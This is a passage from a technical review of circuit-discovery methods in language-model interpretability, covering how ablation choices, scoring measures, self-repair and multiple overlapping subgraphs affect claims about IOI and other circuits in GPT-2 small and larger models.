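The S-inhibition heads send information about which name repeats and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals with prompts in which one was correct and the other reversed. Position had the larger effect, and together the two signals accounted for the name movers' entire preference for "Mary" over the first "John".

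To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the name's score instead. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of their output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time. They speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

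When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their 26-head circuit with its mean, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They left all 12 MLP layers running, though. In early experiments, the model could still do the task when any one MLP layer except the first was removed, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together. The 87% result therefore doesn't show whether the 26 heads would work if everything else were set to zero.

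The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit. Still, the prediction didn't require the heads to work alone, which counts against Yu and colleagues' view that circuits that don't work alone are rarely worth discovering.

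### Setting everything else to zero

Yu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to select subgraphs of GPT-2 small, set everything outside each subgraph to zero, and measured how often the subgraph still gave the right answer. They adjusted ACDC and attribution patching to keep at least as large a share of the edges as DiscoGP, which learns its mask with the excluded parts set to zero. They averaged the results over five runs.

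Besides IOI, they used six grammar tasks and a test of factual recall. The grammar tasks ask, for example, whether "Katherine can't help" should continue with "herself" or "himself". The factual prompts, such as "The capital city of Canada is", cover 12 kinds of fact, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that the full model answers correctly. These are some of the accuracies:

| Task | Chance | ACDC | Attribution patching | DiscoGP |
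|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 50% | 51.6% | 58.3% | 100% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 50% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 98.5% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 50% | 81.0% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| "this lost foot" or "this lost feet" | 50% | 50.2% | 60.7% | 95.1% |
| Factual recall | near 0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 93.1% |

When run alone on IOI, ACDC's circuit does no better than chance. Losing the general tendency to produce names wouldn't by itself explain this, because the score only compares "Mary" with "John", and anything that raises both equally cancels out. But setting the rest of the model to zero could still have removed a constant that some head in the middle of the circuit relies on. When Yu and colleagues removed ACDC's circuit from the full model, accuracy also fell to 50.6%, so the edges ACDC selected matter to the model even though they can't do the task alone.

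The circuits do much better on grammar. The ACDC circuits scored above 80% on four of the six tasks, so a circuit found by patching can sometimes work when run alone.

Factual recall is harder for a circuit found by patching because the right answer competes with many others. If the normal and altered prompts both ask for a capital city, patching can't reveal the components that make the model answer with a city at all. This may be why both kinds of circuit almost always fail. DiscoGP's 93.1% is also somewhat inflated, because it was measured on the questions used to train the masks. On new questions, its 12 sheaves average about 78%, while the circuits from the other two methods still average about 1%.

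Yu and colleagues (2024) did not test Wang and colleagues' 26 heads in this way. They treat ACDC's circuit as equivalent to the published one, but the two differ considerably. ACDC kept about 800 of the model's 32,000 edges, whereas Wang and colleagues removed only heads and left all the connections among the remaining components. The published circuit might also fail when the removed heads are set to zero, but the 51.6% result doesn't show that it would.

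A sheaf could match DiscoGP's perfect score on IOI without detecting that a name repeats. The 2024 paper says that its prompts always mention the repeated name first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", so the right answer is always the second name in the sentence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* used an equal mixture of both orders, and DiscoGP's sheaves still averaged 99.95%. The method therefore doesn't need this shortcut, though a sheaf trained on only one order might use it.

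### What the sheaf keeps

In 2024, Yu and colleagues also compared the heads in ACDC's IOI circuit with those in a DiscoGP sheaf made only of edges. The sheaf had more heads in the lower layers and left out many of ACDC's heads in the middle and upper layers. It kept all 12 MLP layers. In most layers, and especially the lower ones, removing the sheaf's heads from the full model reduced accuracy more than removing ACDC's. Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work on IOI overlooked essential components.

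This is unfair to Wang and colleagues regarding the MLP layers. They had found that the model needs those layers and kept them all running, though they didn't work out what the layers do. The sheaf is consistent with their finding that the layers are needed.

The evidence about lower-layer heads is more interesting but hard to interpret. The sheaf has more heads in those layers, so removing its heads removes more of the model. The later layers also depend on the early ones, so removing early heads may disrupt much of the model even if those heads have little to do with names. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer would show how much of the drop is specific to the sheaf.

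A head may also behave differently in a sheaf than in the full model. The three-edge sheaf that scores 86.7% on IOI contains only one attention head, 10.7, which Wang and colleagues had identified as one of the two negative name movers. In the full model, this head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score, but in the sheaf it somehow leads to "Mary" being predicted.

The sheaf's wiring suggests how it could favor "Mary" over "John". The head's value input receives information from the first MLP layer, but its query and key inputs receive nothing, so its attention can't depend on the words and spreads evenly over the prompt. If the head still lowers the score of any name it attends to, it lowers a name's score once for each time the name appears. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls twice as much and "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

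This still needs an experimental test, such as adding a second "Mary" to the prompt and checking whether the sheaf's preference disappears. If the explanation is right, the sheaf does the task by counting names, using a head that works against the right answer in the full model. Someone who saw only the sheaf would misunderstand what the head normally does.

### Do patched values give away the answer?

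Yu and colleagues think that circuits found by patching fail when run alone because the patched values had been helping them. Their main evidence is that interchange values have a similarity of 0.996 to the originals on IOI, compared with 0.597 for values from a completely different sentence. But high similarity doesn't mean that the patched values contain the answer, as the head that outputs (50, +2) or (50, −2) showed.

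The same point holds in the extreme case where a researcher gives every edge in the network its interchange value. The network then does exactly what it would do on the altered prompt. If that prompt contains three unrelated names, the network has no information that favours "Mary", but the average similarity is still 0.996 because the patched values are the same as before. A better test for a leak is therefore to run an empty circuit, with every edge patched, and see whether it does better than chance.

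Yu and colleagues also trained DiscoGP with means instead of zeros. The resulting subgraph scored 100% on IOI with 2.49% of the edges and 2.14% of the weights, whereas with zeros DiscoGP needed only 2.03% and 1.79%. If the means supplied much of the answer, we would expect the subgraph to need fewer edges than it did with zeros. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because the subgraph's size also depends on how strongly the training rewards sparsity.

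In the same comparison, ACDC scores 51.6% even with mean ablation. If correct, this suggests that its circuit is poor by either standard, but it may be a copying error. The accuracy and share of edges are identical to ACDC's results on IOI with zeros, and the other two numbers are identical to its results on the "foot" or "feet" task.

### Searching with one value and testing with another

ACDC's low score on IOI may also come from a mismatch between search and testing. ACDC chose its edges by patching, but Yu and colleagues tested them with zeros. A search that never uses zeros can drop edges that the subgraph needs to work under that test. Running ACDC's search with zeros as well would show whether the mismatch matters.

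*All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran ACDC on IOI both ways with the same threshold. The table compares these results with others on the same task. Edge counts marked "about" are calculated from percentages.

| Search method | Values during search | Values during test | Edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Yu and colleagues) | patched | zero | about 800 | 51.6% |
| ACDC (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*) | interchange | unclear | 353 | 90.75% |
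| ACDC (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*) | zero | zero | 2,195 | 87.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges only (Yu and colleagues) | zero | zero | about 960 | 100% |
| DiscoGP, edges only (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*) | zero | zero | 987 | 99.95% |

When ACDC searched with zeros, it found subgraphs that worked fairly well alone. This suggests that the mismatch caused at least part of the problem, although Yu and colleagues suggest that greedy methods may be unsuited to finding circuits. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because ACDC kept nearly three times as many edges when it searched with zeros as it did in Yu and colleagues' test, and the extra edges may have helped. When both methods used zeros, DiscoGP did better than ACDC with fewer than half as many edges, so learning the whole mask together seems to be a better way to find a small subgraph that works alone.

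The 90.75% is harder to interpret. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* sets unselected edges to zero "unless otherwise stated", but its table of ACDC results doesn't show which values it used to score the interchange circuits. If it used zeros, circuits found by patching can do IOI alone with only 353 edges, and Yu and colleagues' result would need another explanation. If it used interchange values, the score shows only sufficiency in context and is compatible with their result. Interchange values seem more likely, since the paper describes circuits as typically unable to work alone. Scoring the same 353-edge circuits both ways would settle the question.

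### How the choice of reference changes the result

Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that the choice of ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. A circuit in a larger model shows that results can depend heavily on the details of the ablation, even among researchers who all use mean ablation.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then ask for the label of a new sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model has to work out the rule from the examples. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found heads that record each example's class at its label, and other heads that look up the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence.

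They measured the model's margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. To test their circuit, they kept 67 heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the last token of the prompt. All heads ran normally on the earlier tokens, so this is an easier test than isolating the circuit at every token.

Gao and Gao first replaced each head outside the circuit with its average output on ordinary text. When the labels were invented words such as "zorp" and "quil", the margin fell from +1.13 to −0.79. A random set of heads of the same size scored −0.83, and keeping no heads at all gave −0.82, so this test could not show whether a circuit was good or bad. The averages from ordinary text were 2.5 times as far from the heads' actual outputs as averages from the task's own prompts, and Gao and Gao conclude that the ordinary-text averages put the later layers in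 a state unlike any they had been in before.

The circuit did much better when the averages came from prompts for the same task with the same two labels. It lost only 0.26 of a margin of 1.14, though by then Gao and Gao had added 12 more heads, for a total of 79. When the replacement came from a single other prompt with the same labels, the circuit lost 0.47, while a random set of about the same size lost 0.98 and an empty circuit lost 0.95. The 12 new heads may account for some of the improvement, but they can't explain why the circuit now does so much better than random heads, since the random set had also grown.

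Zeros could cause the same problem, so when a circuit scores near chance with them, we should also check how random circuits of the same size score.

Gao and Gao also found a leak of the kind that worries Yu and colleagues. In an early version of the test, they took replacement values from the next prompt in their dataset. For some tasks, this prompt contained the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels, so it had the same underlying answer. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the 79 heads appeared to do 0.49 better than the full model, but they did 0.28 worse when the replacement values came from a properly matched prompt. In another dataset, the next prompt had its labels swapped, so the replacement values pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

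Patched values can therefore supply the right answer or push the circuit toward a wrong one, and a researcher can prevent both by choosing the reference prompts more carefully. Comparing two kinds of replacement can also help locate information that the circuit is missing. When the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", the circuit did between 0.5 and 0.9 worse with values from a single prompt than with averages. Half of those single prompts had the other label as their answer, so their values would do extra damage only if the heads outside the circuit also carried evidence about the answer.

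### How the choice of measure changes the result

How researchers score a subgraph can matter as much as the replacement value. On the "foot" or "feet" task, DiscoGP's sheaf has a KL divergence of 0.118 from the full model, close to the 0.128 of the circuit that Yu and colleagues found with attribution patching. But the sheaf is right 95.1% of the time, and the circuit only 60.7%.

A subgraph can have a low divergence from the full model and still get the answer wrong if the full model only slightly prefers the right answer. For example, if there are two possible words and the full model gives the right one a probability of 73%, a subgraph that gives it 49% has a divergence of only 0.12 but prefers the wrong word.

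The measure also affects which edges a search keeps. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran Edge Pruning with two training goals. When the goal was to match the full model's probabilities for every token, the IOI circuits had an average of 499 edges and an accuracy of 96.95%, compared with 320 edges and 98.65% when the goal was only to give the right answer. The difference was larger on a task about completing Python documentation, where switching from the first goal to the second reduced the circuits from about 3,400 edges to about 1,750 and raised accuracy from 88.25% to 99.75%. Many of the extra edges probably help to reproduce parts of the output unrelated to the task.

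A circuit can also outperform the full model. Gao and Gao expanded theirs to 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, and its margin on invented words rose to 1.26 above the full model's. Many of the heads they left out suppress the most recent label in the input, much as the negative name movers suppress "Mary". The larger circuit can easily do the task, but if faithfulness means matching the full model, it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit, whose margin was only 0.47 below the full model's.

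## Parts that are needed but not enough, and enough but not needed

Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, and in language models, tests of the two often disagree about the same components.

### Twenty edges that break a task

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between a person and a thing as the next word. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a thing, such as a storm. They scored each prompt by taking the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people and subtracting the average for a similar number of nouns for things. They kept only the prompt pairs for which a model preferred the right kind of noun on both prompts, just under half of all pairs.

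They then ranked each model's edges with a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the altered and normal values. To test necessity, they set the top edges to their altered values. To test sufficiency, they copied the top edges' normal values into a run on the altered prompt, adding edges until they recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts' scores. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 means the score matches the normal prompt's, and 0 means it matches the altered prompt's.

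| Model | Faithfulness without the top 20 edges | Lowest faithfulness without another 20 | Edges in the sufficient circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 1,342 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 4,992 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 12,017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 16,806 |

Removing the top 20 edges almost eliminated the behaviour, and no other tested set of 20 did comparable damage. But restoring the behaviour took between 67 and 840 times as many edges.

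This probably happens because information about the verb enters through a few early edges and then spreads out. In all four models, the first MLP layer is among the most important components, but it contributes little directly to the final preference, which comes mostly from later MLP layers. Cutting the early edges removes information the later layers need, but keeping only those edges leaves out the connections that turn this information into a preference.

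The sufficient circuits may be larger than they need to be. Punzo and colleagues added edges in order of rank instead of looking for the smallest set that works, and the sizes they tried, starting at 30 edges, were more than a third apart. However, none of the circuits they tried that were smaller than those in the table reached 85%.

They also looked for backups by removing either the top 20 edges or the whole circuit and searching again. No new circuit had a faithfulness above 0.06. They take this as further evidence that the edges are necessary, but accept that a more widely distributed backup could exist. However, if every route depends on the first MLP layer, cutting its input would disable the backups too, so this search can't show whether the later parts of the circuit have backups.

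### Heads that take over

In IOI, by contrast, some parts are enough but not needed. Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit was faithful without any backup heads, so the three name movers and the heads that feed them are enough in context. But the model can do the task without the name movers because the backup heads take over.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the right answer's logit.

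Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

To measure this compensation, we have to separate two effects of a head. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit. Its total effect also includes everything that later components do in response to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

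self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

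They describe several ways this can happen. In the simplest, another head performs the same function. The backup name movers are in later layers than the name movers, and on other kinds of text they copy names even when nothing has been removed. They also start copying names on IOI prompts if a researcher gives them the input that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda suggest that earlier components leave a signal that a name is needed, and that the first head to respond adds a signal that the task is done. If a researcher removes that head, a later head can still respond to the first signal. They call this speculative, and note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have such backups.

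In other cases, a later component had been cancelling part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's role. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution but doesn't show that the two components were working against each other.

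Self-repair can even occur when no later component responds at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to some lower value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else comes after the head,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

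For example, if the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this only a rough guide.

Rescaling also matters for the choice of ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that setting outputs to zero can change the size of the residual stream especially strongly. In a small model, zeroing one head's output sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been helping. Tests of sheaves set most of a network to zero, so they may change the scale much more.

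Ablating a single head can therefore make it look less important than it is, or even irrelevant if it has a perfect backup. Researchers can reveal the head's role by removing its backups at the same time, or by holding later components at their normal values. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. Repair is usually partial, and components differ so much in importance that the main ones still stand out. But components near the threshold for inclusion in the circuit may be misclassified.

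### Statistical tests of six circuits

A circuit might score well, or do a lot of damage when removed, simply because it's large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wanted to know when such results are better than chance. They hold that an ideal circuit performs as well as the full model, contains everything the model needs for the task, and has no unnecessary edges. They turned each requirement into a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might lead them to reject:

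- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit has between a 40% and a 60% chance of outscoring the full model.
- **Independence:** After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. To see how strong a relationship could arise by chance, the researchers shuffle the scores between prompts.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge changes the score more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those paths.

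A circuit passes a test if the null hypothesis is not rejected. The tests covered two circuits in compiled programs and four in trained models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the docstring circuit completes Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
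|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring, four-layer model | fail | fail | unclear |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main text lists the circuit as minimal, while the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter significantly.

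The equivalence test is very strict. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three trained circuits did so on 10% or fewer. The test ignores how much the scores differ, so a circuit that does slightly worse than the full model on every prompt fails just as clearly as a useless one.

A circuit may pass the independence test only because the test had too little data to detect a real relationship. The induction data contained only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real differences. They also used zero ablation for the induction circuit and interchange ablation for the other three trained circuits, so the induction circuit's better results may partly reflect the choice of ablation.

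The circuits did better in comparisons with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% of its size. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from outside it.

Damage alone is a poor measure, as one result shows. Replacing the edges of the IOI or greater-than circuit with interchange values did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. This didn't happen when zeros were used instead. Replacing only the circuit mixes values from two prompts, and the mixture can apparently push the output further from the normal answer than the altered prompt does.

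### Prompts on which a circuit fails

A circuit can also be enough on some prompts and fail on others. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the IOI circuit's worst failures. They paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 altered ones and replaced all activations outside the circuit with their values from the altered prompt. Across the million pairs, the circuit's KL divergence from the full model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64.

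Even the average is far worse than the 0.44 in Conmy and colleagues' comparison. They changed only the names in each altered prompt, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and the object differ. Some of the failures may therefore come from replacement values that carry misleading information. In seven of the ten worst cases for the docstring circuit, the altered prompt was the same piece of code, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the normal prompt didn't contain it.

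The IOI circuit failed most badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. These aren't rare exceptions, because the prompts use only eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only when the sentence is romantic. The pattern was even clearer when they used the same altered prompt throughout, so an unlucky choice of replacement values probably isn't the whole explanation.

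By contrast, the greater-than circuit's worst failures were easy to predict. They occurred when the normal prompt had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the altered prompt had an early year, which allows almost any answer. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the full model agreed on the most likely answer.

The animacy circuits also depended on the prompts. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentences from another dataset, with names of people, places and organisations as possible answers. The full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits only 5% to 52%. The circuits usually did much better when only the sentences or only the answers were new.

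Random testing can set a likely upper limit on how common such failures are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a value that at least 95% of cases don't exceed. To rule out failures altogether, researchers need proofs like those that Hadad and colleagues produced for small vision networks.

### Subnetworks that pass both tests

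Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a language model that makes bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current one alone. They trained a mask to choose which individual weights to keep and set the rest to zero. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights reproduced bigram predictions well. Its losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a true bigram model.

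Removing such a subnetwork from a full model made the model repeat a single common token. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect, so the damage wasn't just a result of removing weights from an early layer.

Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetwork is both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction, but their two tests concern different behaviours. The subnetwork is sufficient for predictions based on one token, while the ablation shows that the model needs it to produce any sensible text. They acknowledge that other weights might also be able to make the one-token predictions.

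A further experiment shows that they needed the ablation because a search can find a subnetwork that works alone even if training did not create it. When they gave Pythia 1B random weights everywhere except in its trained embeddings, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the best one in the trained model. Neither search rewarded sparsity, so these subnetworks were much larger than the 0.17% one.

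Chang and Bergen also argue that completeness is stronger than necessity and sufficiency together. They call a part relevant if removing it would change the behaviour in at least one damaged version of the model, and a circuit complete if it contains every relevant part. Removing everything outside a complete circuit, one piece at a time, never changes the behaviour, so the circuit is sufficient. If we remove the circuit first, removing the rest still doesn't change the behaviour, so the model without the circuit behaves like an empty network. The circuit is therefore necessary, as long as an empty network can't do the task.

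A subgraph can be both sufficient and necessary without being complete. Suppose a network gives the right answer only when X is on and at least one of Y and Z is on. {X, Y} works alone, and the network fails without it, so {X, Y} is both sufficient and necessary. But it isn't complete, because it omits Z, which can replace Y. DiscoGP could return {X, Y} for this network, since its training rewards a subgraph that works and a complement that fails.

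Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, also tested both the circuit and its complement, but they looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. Many of their prompts were multiple-choice exam questions. For the altered prompt, they kept the options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

1 − min(|m − c| / |m − a|, 1),

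where m is the full model's logit difference on the normal prompt, a is its logit difference on the altered prompt, and c is the circuit's on the normal prompt.

Each exam question had ten candidate circuits, one built from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and only the most faithful was kept. The kept circuits had 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of those in a small Llama model, and their faithfulness scores averaged about 0.6. Picking the best of ten doesn't alone explain this result, because the best of ten random circuits of similar size scored only about 0.2 on astronomy questions.

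The complements scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on the exam questions, about the same as single random circuits. Wu and Barez take this as evidence that their circuits are necessary. However, the complements scored just as low when the circuits came from weaker search methods and scored badly themselves. Wu and Barez explain that in such cases neither the circuit nor its complement contains a complete working combination of edges, as when the two inputs to an AND gate are split between them. A failing complement is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the right circuit.

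Their measure can also give a complement a low score because it does the task too well. If m is 3, a is 0 and c is 7, the score is 0 even though the complement strongly favours the right answer. This could happen if the circuit includes heads that lower the right answer's score, so researchers should also check whether the complement gets the answer right.

### What each combination of results supports

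The network with X, Y and Z illustrates three of the four possible combinations, and a simple OR gate the other:

| Does the part work when kept? | Does the model work without it? | Example | What a researcher may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | {X, Y} | The part can do the task, and the rest of the model can't. Some backups may be missing. |
| Yes | Yes | One input to an OR gate | The part is one way to do the task. The intact model may or may not use it. |
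| No | No | {X} | The model needs the part, but the part also needs help from elsewhere. |
| No | Yes | {Y} | These tests don't reveal a role, but a backup may be hiding one. |

Each claim applies only to the prompts and the ablation that the researcher used. We learn little from a failure in either test if random parts of the same size also fail.

Punzo and colleagues' results on the animacy task support the claim that all four models need their top 20 edges to distinguish these prompts, but don't establish that the 20 edges perform the task or that the much larger circuits include everything the models use for it.

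## Many different subgraphs that perform the same task

After finding one subgraph that performs a task, researchers can search for another that avoids its edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does this by adding a term to DiscoGP's training loss:

overlap loss = (1 / number of edges in the model) × (sum of σ(l) over the edges in earlier sheaves)

Since σ(l) is the chance of keeping an edge, this is the expected share of the model's edges that the search reuses. Training can reduce this share by switching to new edges, as long as the new sheaf still does the task.

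On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search produced two sheaves that were right on every prompt:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

A and B share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an IoU of 4.1%. That is about twice the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges (an IoU of 1.9%), though the paper describes it as close to chance. Two ordinary DiscoGP runs overlap far more, with an IoU of 18.5%.

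On grammar tasks and Python documentation, the search also found pairs of sheaves with an IoU between 5.1% and 11%, and every sheaf was at least 91% accurate.

A and B differ much less in their nodes than in their edges. Each uses around 70% of the graph's nodes, and the IoU of their nodes is 64.2%. The two sheaves therefore route information differently through many of the same heads and MLP layers.

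### Why removing one sheaf disables the other

The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges. B gets every prompt right by itself, but the complement of A is right only 46.2% of the time. Either B can't work without the 96 edges it shares with A, or some of the roughly 30,000 other edges in the complement interfere with it.

The paper also reports that removing any two edges of the three-edge sheaf from the full model reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to about 31%, which is some evidence that the shared edges matter. If A contains two of those edges, A's complement would probably fail however much of B it included. A sheaf with more than a thousand edges could also pass the complement test because of just two of them, so we learn little about the other edges from the test.

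But adding components can also stop a circuit from working. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, added random components to working circuits in two language models. The enlarged circuits failed the same test 83% of the time in Qwen3-1.7B and 56% of the time in Qwen3-8B. The study replaced components outside the circuit with their values from another prompt, and setting them to zero instead might give different failure rates.

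To help separate these explanations, researchers could remove the 96 shared edges from B and see whether it still performs the task. They could also restore those edges to the complement of A and see whether the complement recovers.

The answer matters because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that its sheaves are "already present and active during standard model operation" rather than backups. If B depends on the shared edges, A and B may be two versions of one mechanism. If other edges interfere with B, B does the task only when a researcher switches those edges off, and they are on in normal operation. Neither case would be evidence that the intact model uses two separate mechanisms. To test that claim, researchers could give B's unshared edges their values from an altered prompt, leave the rest of the model alone, and check whether the model's answer changes.

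### The edges that every run keeps

The paper also ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty and 20 times without it:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per sheaf | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one sheaf | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all 20 sheaves | 20 | 11 |

With the penalty, only 0.15% of the edges that appeared in any sheaf appeared in all of them. The paper concludes that the runs don't converge on a common core. However, adding more runs can lower this percentage but can't raise it, because each new sheaf can only shrink the set of shared edges or enlarge the total.

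A comparison with chance suggests the opposite. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The runs keep selecting edges from the same part of the model, even though the penalty discourages this.

The 11 common edges also score over 90% when everything else is set to zero. Removing three of them from the sheaves lowers average accuracy to 52.3%. This looks more like one small core with varying additions than 20 separate mechanisms.

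### Did isolation reveal a mechanism or create one?

The three-edge sheaf, which runs from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, came from an exhaustive search of the 11-edge core. The paper says that removing any one of these edges from the sheaf leaves its performance essentially unchanged, but the figures it gives are for the full model:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
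|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Inside the sheaf, the three edges form a single chain. Removing any of them cuts the only route from the input to the output, so the sheaf would give the same output for every prompt. All three edges are therefore necessary in the sheaf, even though the full model can still perform the task when any one of them is removed.

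The drop after a second removal is puzzling. The first removal has already broken the chain, and the model still gets nearly every prompt right, so the chain isn't necessary. The second edge must matter through some other route. For example, the first MLP layer sends information to components throughout the model. The large drop from removing the last two edges is harder to explain, since one of them affects only head 10.7 and the other is that head's direct connection to the output. This result needs replicating. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually ranks the wrong name above the right one.

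Isolation probably created the chain's way of doing the task. Head 10.7 normally lowers the right name's score, and in the sheaf it may favour that name only by lowering the repeated name's score twice. Cutting the head's edge to the output barely changes the full model's accuracy, so this test gives no evidence that the model normally relies on this method.

To show that the three edges are avoidable, the paper split the IOI prompts by the order of the names and banned all three edges. DiscoGP still found sparse sheaves that worked for each order. But the right answer is always the first name in one half of the prompts and the second name in the other, so a sheaf could succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name repeats. On the mixed prompts, where this shortcut fails, banning the three edges kept DiscoGP from finding any sheaf above 80%. Researchers could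 check for the shortcut by testing each sheaf on the other name order, where a sheaf that uses the shortcut would give the wrong name almost every time.

### A theorem about matching circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical argument that many circuits with little overlap should exist. It makes three main assumptions:

- The model has no normalisation steps.
- On every prompt, the model's top answer leads all others by a logit margin of at least γ.
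- A circuit's effect on the logits is approximately the sum of its edges' separate effects.

Finding two matching circuits then resembles the subset-sum problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Suppose edge p adds 2 to Mary's lead on one prompt and 1 on another, edge q adds 1 and 2, and edge r adds 3 and 3. The circuits {p, q} and {r} each add 3 on both prompts, but they share no edges.

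The proof extends this idea by counting:

1. List each edge's effects on m logits for N prompts, which gives D = N × m numbers per edge.
2. For each circuit with s edges, add up its edges' lists. If the model has E edges, there are C(E, s) such circuits, where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges from E.
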